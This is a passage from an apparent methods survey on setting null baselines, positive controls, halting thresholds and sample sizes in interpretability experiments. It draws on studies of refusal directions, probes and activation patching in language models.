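The refusal direction's score hardly changed, so the conclusion depended entirely on the controls. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that adjusting the null cannot settle such a case, and that researchers need to measure at another token or with another prompt format.

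Researchers also can't rely on a model's reputation for having or lacking extreme activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above about 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson found a single coordinate that accounted for 32 per cent of the variance. That coordinate dominated at the tokens of the request, but not at the last token before the answer, where dividing by the standard deviation moved the null only from 0.148 to 0.114. A null that works at one token may therefore be useless at another in the same model.

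### A positive control below the null

Reblitz-Richardson measured the decision to refuse at the last token before the answer. In OLMo-3, the moral directions had projections of only 0.40 to 0.47 at that token, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A low projection there therefore could not establish that a direction had nothing to do with morality, because the moral directions failed the same test.

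This time no single coordinate was to blame. The largest held 0.2 per cent of the variance, and dividing by the standard deviation only lowered the null to 0.52. But the activations at that token effectively used few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 14.7. A typical random direction's projection onto a three-dimensional subspace is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{14.7}} \approx 0.45$$

In 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, it would be 0.027. In such a narrow space, a projection of 0.45 doesn't distinguish a moral direction from a random one.

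Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats a positive control below the null as a sign that the position is invalid for this test, not as evidence that the direction is absent. Researchers can still compare two directions from that token. The refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement had a cosine of 0.10, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.41.

That low cosine rules out a close alignment between the directions for refusing and judging, but two unrelated directions could easily have produced it. In a 15-dimensional space with equal variance in every direction, about 29 per cent of random pairs have an absolute cosine of 0.10 or less. Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation of the result as active separation therefore seems too strong. The test would also have missed a moderate alignment, because a cosine had to exceed about 0.46 to count as a detection.

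The study's original rule for spotting invalid positions, which rejected any with a participation ratio below 30, was also faulty. With only 64 examples, the ratio can't exceed 63, and some healthy positions scored between 22 and 29. The revised rule compares the ratio with its value after shuffling each coordinate's numbers across the examples, which preserves the variances but destroys the correlations. At the last token, the ratio was only 4 to 8 per cent of its shuffled value in all four models studied.

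Even the revised rule would have rejected a usable position. In GPT-OSS-20B, the last token had 8 per cent of the shuffled value, but the positive control still exceeded the null (0.53 against 0.48). Reblitz-Richardson therefore uses the positive control to decide whether a position is usable.

### A check with only one limit

The third failure involved a check on arithmetic. To find which parts of OLMo-3 produce the refusal direction, Reblitz-Richardson split the activation along that direction into contributions from the attention heads and the model's other components. The contributions should add up to the actual value, so their sum divided by that value should be 1. The check required a ratio of at least 0.90.

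The ratio of 3.05 passed because the control had only a lower limit, which catches missing contributions but not contributions that are too large. These were too large because the calculation left out a step in OLMo-3, which rescales the output of each block of components before adding it to the activation. Many other models don't rescale at that point, so the same code works on them.

The correct calculation multiplies each contribution by

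$$\frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

where $x$ is the block's whole output and $\gamma$ is a set of scaling factors that the model learned in training. This brought the ratio to 0.9999. The new check requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10.

The error also distorted the comparison between components. The share from components other than attention heads rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the correction, so dividing everything by three would not have been enough.

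The halting rule in the truth experiment also has no lower limit, so it did not catch the inverted training labels, which produced a score of 22 per cent. That score is nearly eight standard deviations below chance, and almost any lower limit would have caught the mistake.

Other measures have a target value that a score can overshoot. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits both by the area under their faithfulness curve and by the area between that curve and 1. A circuit that outperforms the full model does well on the first measure but loses points on the second.

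A control is an even better check when its correct result is known exactly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how much information a simplified model of a physical system preserves, using a score that must equal exactly 1 when the simplification discards nothing. Three early versions of the score failed this check, though none had given an obviously wrong number. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested its method for counting the dimensions a computation uses on a random network built from four hidden variables. The method correctly returned 4, but it returned 3 for a task that used only two of the variables. The paper could therefore treat its later counts as upper bounds.

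### What the research programme corrected, and what it may have missed

Reblitz-Richardson pre-registered the work and published each later change as a dated amendment, several of which replaced a conclusion. With 11 pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal depends on something outside the moral subspace, because one patch had a detectable effect and another did not. But two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of a detection limit. A direct comparison of the effects with 23 pairs supported only a weaker conclusion, which was later replaced after a different test.

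In another case, steering Llama along a direction for harmfulness had reversed 23 per cent of its decisions to comply or refuse, but the experiment had no control with random directions. Reblitz-Richardson later compared the harmfulness direction with 20 random ones of the same length, at two strengths. The harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while the 95th percentile of the random directions' reversal rates was 61 per cent at one strength and 83 per cent at the other. The original figure therefore failed to replicate, and such reversals aren't specific to harmfulness.

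All of this evidence comes from one research programme, which showed each failure on only one or two of its four models. The oversized contributions, for instance, appeared only in OLMo-3. Dividing by the standard deviation can also shrink real differences between directions along with the misleading ones.

The paper can't estimate how many failures its checks missed, because it includes only the ones someone noticed. One error was found only after publication. An earlier paper by the same author reported that late and early layers differ 7- to 15-fold in a measure of fragility, but the difference shrank to about twofold after a correction for the size of the activations. A fresh reading caught this, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the written checks would have caught it.

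### Why a null result needs a positive control

A patching experiment can return a null result because the method could never have worked. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations contain a skill it has just read about. They write two prompts that end with the same question, but only the first opens with a description of the skill. They copy the activations at the question from the first run into the second. The model still can't perform the skill, so they conclude that those activations don't contain it.

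A positive control could use two prompts that open with different countries and end with the same question about the capital. Other experiments have shown that patching can change such an answer. If patching fails here too, the method is at fault. The model can still attend to the opening of its prompt as it writes its answer, and the patch left that opening unchanged.

A positive control for activation patching can succeed for a trivial reason. If the researchers patch every layer at the last token and look only at the next word, they have copied the prediction, so the patch is bound to work. The control is informative only if it patches the same layers as the real experiment and measures the answer the same number of tokens after the patch.

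Positive controls don't always work as intended, either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* studied sparse autoencoder features that were active mainly before one token, such as a word ending. It ablated each feature and tested whether the model got worse at predicting that token specifically. Of 405 features, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were equally active but associated with other tokens.

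The features that failed may have had no specific effect, or the test may have been too insensitive to find one. To distinguish these explanations, the paper also ablated directions that should have had a strong effect on the token, computed from the gradient of its score:

| Model and layer | Features that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
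| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 55% | 19% |

In layer 8 of the larger model, ordinary features passed six times as often as the directions that were supposed to pass. The positive control was probably at fault, not the test. The paper estimates sensitivity from the smaller model alone, where the test detected 90 per cent of the positive controls. That figure may be too high, because the paper used the same score to decide which controls were valid.

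The same paper abandoned another test because its positive control failed. The test measured whether a method for tracking the steps in a model's reasoning could tell real reasoning from scrambled text. The separation was close to chance, which would have suggested a serious flaw in the method if the positive control had worked. But the control scored only 0.39, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the failure to its use of a 7-billion-parameter model in place of the method's original 27-billion-parameter one.

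A positive control can also apply the same intervention but measure a different outcome. When Reblitz-Richardson patched Llama with activations from matched requests, the effect on refusal varied erratically in size and sign. The same patches changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the patching worked. The problem was that Llama already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests, which left refusal little room to rise.

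### Controls with too few examples

A control that works perfectly can still miss a fault if it has too few examples. Suppose that the researchers in the truth experiment score the real probe on 200 statements but, to save time, score the shuffled-label probe on only 25. They treat the control as positive if its accuracy is significantly above 50 per cent at the 5 per cent level, which takes at least 18 correct answers out of 25, or 113 out of 200. For a single probe at a layer chosen in advance, and with independent statements, the probabilities of a positive control are:

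| True accuracy on shuffled labels | 25 statements | 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no fault) | 2% | 4% |
| 55% | 6% | 36% |
| 60% | 15% | 86% |
| 70% | 51% | Over 99% |

A leak that raises accuracy to 60 per cent would escape the small control 85 per cent of the time. If the researchers then report that shuffled labels gave no significant result, they are mostly reporting the size of their control. (With the fixed limit of 55 per cent, a small control has the opposite problem, since a sound probe gets 14 or more out of 25 right about a third of the time.)

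A useful summary is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80 per cent. In this example, it is about 27 percentage points above chance with 25 statements and 9 points with 200. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail, reports this figure for six controls with 50 to 114 pairs of runs each. None showed a difference of more than 3 points, but their minimum detectable effects were 17 to 23 points, so the paper says the results don't show equivalence.

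An experiment can pass its positive control and still be unable to detect the effect under study, because the known effect may be much larger. In *STEERCHECK*, for instance, switching a model to French was easier to detect than making its text less toxic. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, describes a physiological experiment in which the positive controls passed and the main result was null. Only a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. The paper recommends reporting such a calculation alongside the positive controls.

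Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating the required sample size before the experiment, using the variation in data already saved. For one comparison between refusal and moral judgement in OLMo-3, the calculation indicated that about 140 pairs of requests would be needed. The study had 42, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the result was inconclusive, as predicted.

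For the erratic patches in Llama, the same calculation showed that no practical number of pairs would help. The comparison divided by an effect that was close to zero because the model already refused nearly everything, so the comparison's confidence interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Reblitz-Richardson cancelled the planned rerun and measured the opposite change instead, removing harmful content from requests the model refused.

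## Setting the threshold before the run

The researchers in the truth experiment stop if any of their 60 shuffled-label probes scores above 55 per cent. Whether that rule makes sense depends on how high the best of 60 such probes usually scores when nothing is wrong with the experiment.

### How often the 55 per cent rule stops a sound experiment

On shuffled labels, a sound probe can only guess. Its accuracy on $n$ statements has a standard deviation of

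$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 statements. The 55 per cent limit is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance, and a normal curve has about 8 per cent of its area beyond that point. The exact probability of 111 or more correct answers is a little lower, at 6.9 per cent.

A false alarm rate of 7 per cent might be tolerable for one probe. With 60 probes, about four of them will exceed the limit on average. If the scores are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

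$$1 - (1 - 0.069)^{60} \approx 0.986$$

So the rule would stop almost every sound experiment. The highest of 60 such scores averages about 58 per cent.

To bring the overall false-halt rate down to 5 per cent, the researchers need a limit that each probe exceeds with some much smaller probability $p$:

$$1 - (1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.00085$$

The limit is 3.14 standard deviations above chance, or about 61 per cent accuracy. Rounded up to whole statements, this means the experiment stops if any probe gets 123 or more right, which gives a false-halt rate of 4.1 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5 per cent by 60, gives practically the same limit.

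If the researchers have a reason to keep 55 per cent, they need more statements. The limit has to be 3.14 standard deviations above chance, so

$$n = \left(\frac{3.14 \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 985$$

That is nearly five times as many as they have. The problem gets worse in larger searches, and circuit researchers may screen thousands of neurons. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists methods for testing many hypotheses at once among the things statisticians could still develop for this research.

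### Why the formula is not enough

The 60 scores are not independent, because all twelve layers share the same five shuffles. A shuffle that produces a high score by chance at layer 6 will often produce one at layer 7 too.

If the twelve layers always agreed, there would be only five independent scores, and the 55 per cent rule would stop 30 per cent of sound experiments instead of 98.6 per cent. A limit of 58 per cent would then be enough to bring that rate below 5 per cent. The right limit therefore lies between 58 and 61 per cent, depending on how similar the layers are. Choosing 61 per cent to be safe is legitimate, but more faults will go undetected.

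The statements can also be related. Suppose the 200 held-out statements are 50 facts in four wordings each, and the researchers shuffle the labels by fact, much as Kong and Li shuffled theirs by scenario. If a probe gives all four wordings the same answer, it makes only 50 independent guesses, and the standard deviation doubles to 7.1 points. A single sound probe then exceeds 61 per cent about 6 per cent of the time. Even the corrected rule would stop at least a quarter of sound experiments.

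If researchers shuffle only the training labels and score the probe on the real test labels, the way they fit the probe can also affect the spread of scores. Suppose truth is one of the strongest directions in the activations. A probe trained on random labels will often partly align with that direction or its opposite by chance, so it might score 60 per cent after one shuffle and 40 after the next. How closely it aligns depends on the fitting method and its settings, so a formula based on the number of statements alone can't give the spread.

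Correlation between layers makes false alarms rarer under the "any probe" rule, but not under every rule. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, studied rules for deciding at which layer a property first becomes readable. A common choice is the first of three consecutive layers at which a probe beats its null threshold. They tested this rule on artificial data with 65 stages, in which a weak signal began at stage 20 and the noise at neighbouring stages was strongly correlated. The rule placed the onset at stage 1. Resampling the data did not reveal the error, since every resample returned an onset. Requiring five consecutive stages gave the right answer.

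Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then measured the false alarms on real activations from Boltz-1, a network that predicts how proteins and smaller molecules fit together. The probes had to identify which parts of a protein line the pocket where another molecule binds. For the null, they shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and used the same shuffle at all 48 layers, because a new shuffle at each layer would have destroyed the correlation they wanted to measure. Each layer's threshold was the fifth-highest of its 100 null scores. To find the false alarm rate, they tested each null run against thresholds rebuilt from the other 99, because a run that helps set a threshold is less likely to exceed it.

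The last column below gives the range over four groups of proteins. The middle column is calculated by assuming 48 independent layers, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| Layers in a row above threshold | Expected if layers were independent | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 68–71% |
| 2 | About 10% | 22–32% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 12–17% |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | 4–7% |

Correlation reduced the false alarms of the one-layer rule but multiplied those of the three-layer rule by more than twenty. A researcher who assumed independence would therefore have overestimated the first rule's false-alarm rate and greatly underestimated the second's. The five-layer rule's rate was close to the intended 5 per cent, although a rate measured on 100 null runs is uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

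Under the calibrated rule, the probes beat their thresholds at every layer in all four groups. The onset was therefore the first layer in each, and could not distinguish the groups. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues reported that result without redefining the measure, and compared the groups on a second measure they had declared beforehand.

### Simulating the whole control

The researchers in the truth experiment can avoid all these assumptions by running the control many times and seeing what it does.

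1. Set aside pilot statements of the same kind, which won't appear in the experiment itself, with the same numbers for training and testing.
2. Run the complete control on them, with five shuffles, twelve layers and 60 probes. Record only the highest of the 60 scores.
3. Repeat this $B$ times with new shuffles.
4. Sort the $B$ highest scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the false-halt rate they want:

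$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(B+1) \rceil$$

5. Fix the threshold and check it on new null runs.
6. Plant faults of known sizes, and count how many the control misses.

The second step accounts for the number of probes and the correlation between them, because the rule depends only on the highest score.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used the formula in step 4 for each layer. With $B = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 96th value. As in a permutation test, a sound experiment is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its highest score is above the 96th value with probability 5/101, or 4.95 per cent. Accuracies here change in steps of half a point, so there will be ties. Halting only when a score is strictly above the threshold keeps the probability of halting a sound experiment at or below 4.95 per cent.

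The pilot has to match the experiment in anything that affects the spread, such as the number of test statements, how they group into facts, and the probe's settings. If the researchers later add a layer or change the probe, they need to rerun the pilot. The threshold is valid for only one check of the control. Researchers who want to check repeatedly as results arrive need a method like the one in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), whose estimates stay valid under repeated checks.

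### How many null runs are enough

The 4.95 per cent is an average over all the pilots the researchers might have run, and their own pilot may have produced unusually low or high scores. With 100 null runs, the true false-halt rate of the resulting threshold falls between 1.6 and 9.9 per cent in 95 per cent of pilots. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to about 3.7 to 6.4 per cent, but this requires 60,000 probes. For ridge regression, Braun's shortcut makes it practical to fit that many.

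Twenty null runs are too few to set a reliable halting threshold. If the threshold is the highest of the 20 results, the next null run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it, so the false-halt rate averages 4.8 per cent. But 36 per cent of such pilots give a threshold with a true false-halt rate above 5 per cent, and 12 per cent give one with a rate above 10 per cent.

Twenty draws are too few for anything more extreme. Software will still return a 97.5th percentile, usually by interpolating between the two highest values, but a further null result exceeds it with a probability between 4.8 and 9.5 per cent, not 2.5. Raj's comparisons with the 97.5th percentile of 20 control directions were therefore easier to pass than they sound. At least 39 draws are needed to set a threshold that a null result exceeds 2.5 per cent of the time.

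Another reason to record the highest score from each run is that doing so captures the correlations between probes without requiring more of them. Estimating a single-probe limit that a sound probe exceeds only 0.085 per cent of the time takes at least 1,170 null probes, while nineteen complete runs use 1,140. Both figures are minimums and would give a very noisy threshold.

The check on new null runs has a minimum too. If none of $m$ independent new runs halts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the false-halt rate is

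$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

It falls below 5 per cent only when $m$ is at least 59. But a threshold with a true false-halt rate of exactly 5 per cent would produce no halts in 59 runs only about 5 per cent of the time. To demonstrate a rate below 5 per cent, rather than just aim for it, researchers have to set the threshold higher than the 95th percentile, which makes them miss more faults.

### What a stricter threshold costs

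A simulation from a different field gives an idea of the trade-off between false halts and missed faults. In *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026) studied when a learned rule for choosing measurements should replace a laboratory's fixed plan. Their system switches to the learned rule when a score exceeds a threshold. The simulated cases include null ones, where switching brings no benefit, and positive ones, where it does. Switching in a null case corresponds to a false halt, and not switching in a positive case corresponds to a missed fault.

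The researchers used 140 null cases to choose the threshold, a separate 500 to confirm it and another 400 for the final test. They wanted the 99.5 per cent upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate to be below 5 per cent, which requires at least 104 null cases even if there are no false alarms. With 140 cases, they had to set the threshold at the highest null score, because even one null case above the threshold would have put the limit at 5.2 per cent.

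None of the 500 confirmation cases exceeded that threshold. Bi and colleagues then compared it with other rules on the 400 remaining null cases and 500 positive ones:

| Threshold | False alarms in 400 null cases | Upper limit on the false alarm rate | Positive cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1.8% | 86.4% |
| 95% point of a fitted normal curve | 1 | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| 95th percentile of the 140 null scores | 21 | 8.8% | 91.6% |
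| Highest of the 140 null scores | 0 | 1.3% | 68.4% |

The comparison also had three reference points, which were always switching, never switching, and switching with perfect knowledge of the right answer.

The 95th percentile worked as intended, giving false alarms in 5.25 per cent of null cases, but we can't conclude from 400 cases that its true rate is below 5 per cent. Using the highest null score as the threshold gave no false alarms but missed 31.6 per cent of the positive cases, nearly four times as many as the percentile missed. The normal curve gave a much stricter threshold than the percentile, although both are labelled "95 per cent", so the choice of method mattered more than the nominal level.

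In hindsight, the simple zero threshold looks best. With one false alarm, it still met the 5 per cent requirement on these cases, and it detected 18 percentage points more of the positive cases than the strict threshold. But Bi and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main result, and only the strict threshold had been through the confirmation stage. The score also relies on outcomes that nobody would know in practice. The table is therefore useful for showing the trade-off, but not for ranking methods.

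Null cases were scarce outside the simulation. The largest of the 13 physical archives had 59 independent sessions, well short of 104. Interpretability researchers can get another null run just by shuffling again. But reshuffling the same pilot statements doesn't show how the control would behave on different statements, so a few sets of pilot statements are better than one.

### Planting faults to measure what the control misses

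A control that never halts a run has a false-halt rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that the control works. To test that, the researchers have to break the experiment on purpose and check whether the control halts it.

For the truth experiment, they might plant different numbers of copied statements and let each copy share its original's label after the shuffle. They then run the whole control many times and count how often it fails to halt. If the probes memorise every copy, the missed-fault rates can be calculated for the two extreme cases described above:

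| Copied statements | Average control accuracy | Missed if the twelve layers always agree (limit 58%) | Missed if all 60 scores are independent (limit 61%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 55% | 40% | 15% |
| 40 | 60% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

The control reliably detects 40 copies and usually misses 10. The independent case does better with 20 copies despite its higher limit, because it has 60 chances to cross the limit instead of five. Missing 10 copies 72 per cent of the time may be acceptable, since they add at most 5 points to the real score. If an error of that size would change the conclusion, the researchers need more statements.

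These numbers depend on the copies sharing labels. If each copy gets its own label, as in the original control, about 95 per cent of experiments with 40 copies pass with the fault present, the same proportion as when nothing is wrong. Planting the fault reveals this problem, but the null runs do not.

Some faults lower the real result without changing the null. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues first tried Boltz-2, a newer version of their protein network, they found that its published weights lacked 128 parameters that its code expected. The software fills such gaps with random values, so the model ran normally but returned activations that were partly noise. Shuffled labels would still have scored at chance. To test whether an experiment would reveal a fault like this, researchers need to plant an effect that the experiment should detect.

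A weak signal takes longer to rise above a threshold than a strong one, even if both begin at the same layer. To measure this delay, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also generated pairs of artificial signals that started at the same layer and differed only in strength. They would attribute a difference in onset in the real results to timing only if it was larger than the delay. They didn't subtract the delay from the real results because it depends on how they built the artificial data.

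Researchers choose the size of the planted fault, and a single guess can make any design look adequate. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether an automated score for manuscripts predicts the outcome of peer review, simulated its analysis over a range of true effects before collecting data. In simulated data, its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 94 per cent of the time. Researchers can likewise vary the size of the planted fault and plot how often the control misses it, so that readers can judge the control by the fault size that concerns them.

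Such a calculation can also show that a test isn't worth running. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for representations of what a language model is about to do, found an advantage of only about 0.02 in its development data. Even a test with 600 families of items would have had only roughly a 35 per cent chance of detecting it. The study left the test out because a null result would have wrongly looked like a refutation.

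Interpretability researchers still have little guidance on sample sizes. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the claimed mechanism and test it blind on new models. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and finally test whether the claim holds under different conditions with all settings unchanged. Bugaud derives sample-size guidelines for each stage from power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size.

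In Bugaud's example, a rule with a threshold fixed in advance had 92.0 per cent recall on new networks, so it missed 8 per cent of those that had the mechanism. Its precision was 97.8 per cent, so 2.2 per cent of the networks it flagged didn't have the mechanism. Unlike a false alarm rate, that figure depends on how common the mechanism is, and the same rule would have had lower precision if the mechanism had been rarer among the 300 networks. Researchers who borrow sample sizes from another study should check which of these error rates the sizes were meant to control.

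### Fixed scores, percentiles, caps and ratios

Researchers can express a threshold in several ways, and the same control may pass under one and fail under another.

| Form | Example in the truth experiment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | Stop if any probe exceeds 61% | Chance may not be where theory puts it |
| z-score | Stop if any probe is more than 3.14 standard deviations above the null average | The null scores may not follow a normal curve |
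| Null percentile | Stop if the highest probe exceeds the 96th of 100 simulated maximums | It takes many null runs |
| Cap on the null | Stop if random directions change more than 5% of answers | The cap may suit one model and not another |
| Ratio to the real effect | Stop if the control's gain over chance is more than half the real gain | A large real effect excuses a large fault |
| Upper confidence limit | Continue only if the limit is below 55% | Small experiments fail even when they are sound |

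A fixed score is the easiest threshold to state and check, but it can be wrong from the start. *Before the Choice* planned to use a chance level of 0.25 for pairs of predictions, which is the probability that two independent guesses are both right. But the guesses may not be independent, and if a model's two guesses always differ and so do the correct answers, both guesses are right half the time. Before recording any activations, the study switched to a test that randomly flips the signs of averages. In the protein study, a random ranking would have scored between 0.065 and 0.079, depending on the group, but the thresholds from shuffled labels were about 0.016 higher. Using the random-ranking scores as thresholds would have counted some noise as signal.

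A z-score adjusts for the centre and spread of the null distribution, but researchers often pair it with a cutoff of 2 out of habit. With 60 independent probes, that cutoff would stop about three quarters of sound experiments.

A cap on the control's effect suits experiments in which the control is expected to have some effect. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) study when a reasoning model that has stated an answer can stop generating. They briefly switch off a set of coordinates that encourage the model to continue, and measure how much its tendency to stop increases. They do the same with two random sets of equal size. They accept the answer only if the real set increases the tendency by at least 6 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) more than the stronger random set does, and neither random set shifts it by more than 0.75. If a random set exceeds that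 cap, the model is sensitive to any disturbance at that point, and they discard the comparison however large the difference is.

Qi and Jiang had used both thresholds on an 8-billion-parameter model. When they applied them to a smaller model, with an added rule about where in the text the test could run, the model stopped early on three questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. In these cases, the real set beat the random ones by 8.4 to 9.4 logits, and the random sets shifted the tendency by 0.47 to 0.56, so both conditions held comfortably. Qi and Jiang later lowered the cap on the random sets' shift to 0.4375 for the smaller model, and it caused no such errors on 256 new prompts. A cap is in the units of one model's outputs, so its error rate on another model is unknown.

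Ratios, such as the 0.50 bound in *What Would Falsify It?*, have the advantage of having no units, but a halting rule based on one sets a limit that depends on the real result. Suppose chance is 50 per cent and the control scores 63 per cent. If the real probe scores 78 per cent, half of its gain over chance is 14 points, so the limit is 64 per cent and the control passes. If the real probe scores 60 per cent, the limit is 55 per cent and the same control fails. A leak that raises both scores therefore also raises the limit, which makes the leak harder to detect. Researchers also can't apply the rule until they have seen the real result, and by then they have a reason to want the control to pass.

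### Why "not significant" doesn't mean absent

Many papers use none of these thresholds and report only that the control was not significant. If a single shuffled-label probe, at a layer chosen in advance, gets 110 of the 200 statements right, the one-sided p-value is 0.09, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. But the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the probe's true accuracy is about 61 per cent, so the data are compatible with anything from no leak to one that raises accuracy by 11 points.

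In a significance test, researchers assume the experiment is sound unless the evidence against it is strong, which is why the control with only 25 statements usually missed a 10-point leak. To claim that a fault is absent, or at least small, they need an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the fault is too large and requires evidence that it isn't. They set the largest fault they will tolerate, called the margin, and continue only if the upper confidence limit for the fault's size is below it.

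With a margin of 5 points, the upper limit must be below 55 per cent. A probe tested on 200 statements must then get no more than 97 right to pass, slightly fewer than the 100 expected by chance. A sound probe would pass only 36 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 620 statements.

The researchers can do better by pooling their five shuffles. This gives 1,000 predictions at each layer, and the upper limit stays below 55 per cent if the pooled accuracy is 52.3 per cent or less. A sound layer passes 93 per cent of the time, and a layer with a fault of 5 points or more passes at most 5 per cent of the time. If every layer has to pass, a sound experiment passes between 42 and 93 per cent of the time, again depending on how similar the layers are. Pooling assumes that a fault affects all five shuffles. It would dilute a bug that affected only one seed, and the rule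 based on the highest score would be more likely to catch that bug.

The same reasoning applies when researchers observe no errors. In two large tests on multiple-choice questions, 1,019 answers would have been right without Qi and Jiang's method, and the method made none of them wrong. The upper 95 per cent limit on the rate of harm is therefore 0.29 per cent. But the method stopped the model early on only 114 of those answers, and for these the limit is 2.6 per cent. The second limit is the relevant one for judging how safe it is to stop early.

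The margin is a judgment about how large a fault would have to be to change the conclusion. If the real probe scores 78 per cent, a fault that inflated the score by 5 points would leave 73 per cent, which still supports the claim that the activations predict truth. A margin of 5 points is too wide if the claim is that layer 8 beats layer 7 by 3 points.

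## Halting an experiment while it runs

Once the researchers in the truth experiment have fixed their limit at 61 per cent and started the run, they may want to stop early for several reasons. A shuffled-label probe may cross the limit. The real probe may do so badly that the remaining statements can't change the outcome, or so well that scoring the rest seems a waste of time.

### What each halt means

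| Reason to stop | Rule in the truth experiment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A control shows a fault | A shuffled-label probe exceeds 61% | Uninterpretable |
| The experiment can no longer settle the question | The real probe can't reach significance on the statements left | Inconclusive |
| The evidence already suffices | The real probe crosses a limit that allows for early looks | Positive |

Suppose the real probe, at a layer chosen in advance, needs 113 correct answers out of 200 to be significantly better than chance. After 180 statements it has 92. Even if it gets the last 20 right, it will only reach 112, so the researchers can stop. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, calls this curtailment, and uses "futility" for stopping when success is still possible but very unlikely. Stopping for either reason doesn't show that the effect is absent. A score of 92 out of 180 is compatible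 with a true accuracy of up to about 57 per cent, and only an equivalence test could justify concluding that there is no effect.

An uninterpretable run counts neither for nor against the hypothesis, even when the result matches the prediction. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied small language models that learn to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later lose the rule. They edited the training text to find out how much contrary evidence destroys the rule. A prediction became "unscoreable" if the measurement failed its preconditions or if the edit damaged unrelated abilities. The middle of three doses of contrary evidence destroyed the rule in all three training runs, as predicted, but it also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so they didn't count the prediction as a success.

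### Running the controls first

To keep the real results from influencing how they judge the controls, researchers can run the controls first, while those results are still hidden:

1. **Freeze the plan.** Fix the code, the data split, the thresholds and the verdict for each outcome. Store a hash of every file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
2. **Verify the files.** Recompute the hashes before the run, and don't start if any of them differ.
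3. **Run the positive control.** If the known effect doesn't appear, halt and record "uninterpretable".
4. **Run the negative controls.** If one crosses its threshold, halt and record "uninterpretable".
5. **Open the real results.** Apply the main test, with any early-stopping rule from step 1, and record "positive", "negative" or "inconclusive".
6. **Log every run,** including the ones that halted or crashed, with the reason.

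Software can enforce much of this. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment runs only if the protocol file matches the committed version byte for byte. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), which studies language models that vary how long they compute, used a program that checked the hashes of the protocol, the model and 24 code files. The program also wouldn't start if a report or failure record already existed, which made it hard to run the final test twice and keep the better result.

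The plan also needs a rule for reruns. In an earlier example, a control with 200 statements caught a 10-point leak 86 per cent of the time. If the researchers run it up to three times with new shuffles and accept the first pass, they miss the leak in 36 per cent of cases ($1 - 0.86^3$) instead of 14. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) allowed further runs after its last planned experiment only if a genuine technical error had invalidated one. Before a fifth attempt at one part of its experiment, *Adversarial Test-Hardening* committed to recording that part as missing if the attempt failed, and did so when it failed.

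A halt can lead to a new experiment. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* ended its development stage because neither candidate method beat the best baseline by the required 0.02. An exploratory analysis then found that the ranking depended on how each method's settings were chosen. One candidate trailed by 0.024 under the original selection rule but led by 0.053 under another. The study did not reverse the halt, but wrote a new protocol for a single test on unseen data.

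### Two protocols in use

In *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, Xun (2026) trained transformers with a "library" of slots, each meant to handle one type of evidence, to test whether labelling the evidence types during training makes the slots specialise. Xun measured specialisation as the mutual information between slots and types, and compared it with 2,000 random permutations. An earlier version of the analysis had combined the data in a way that leaked information, and had produced false positives.

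Xun therefore added a check that two kinds of control model, trained without the type labels, score within two standard deviations of the permutation average. If either kind falls outside that range, the result for the labelled models cannot be interpreted.

| Model size | Labelled models (z-scores) | Unlabelled controls (z-scores) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
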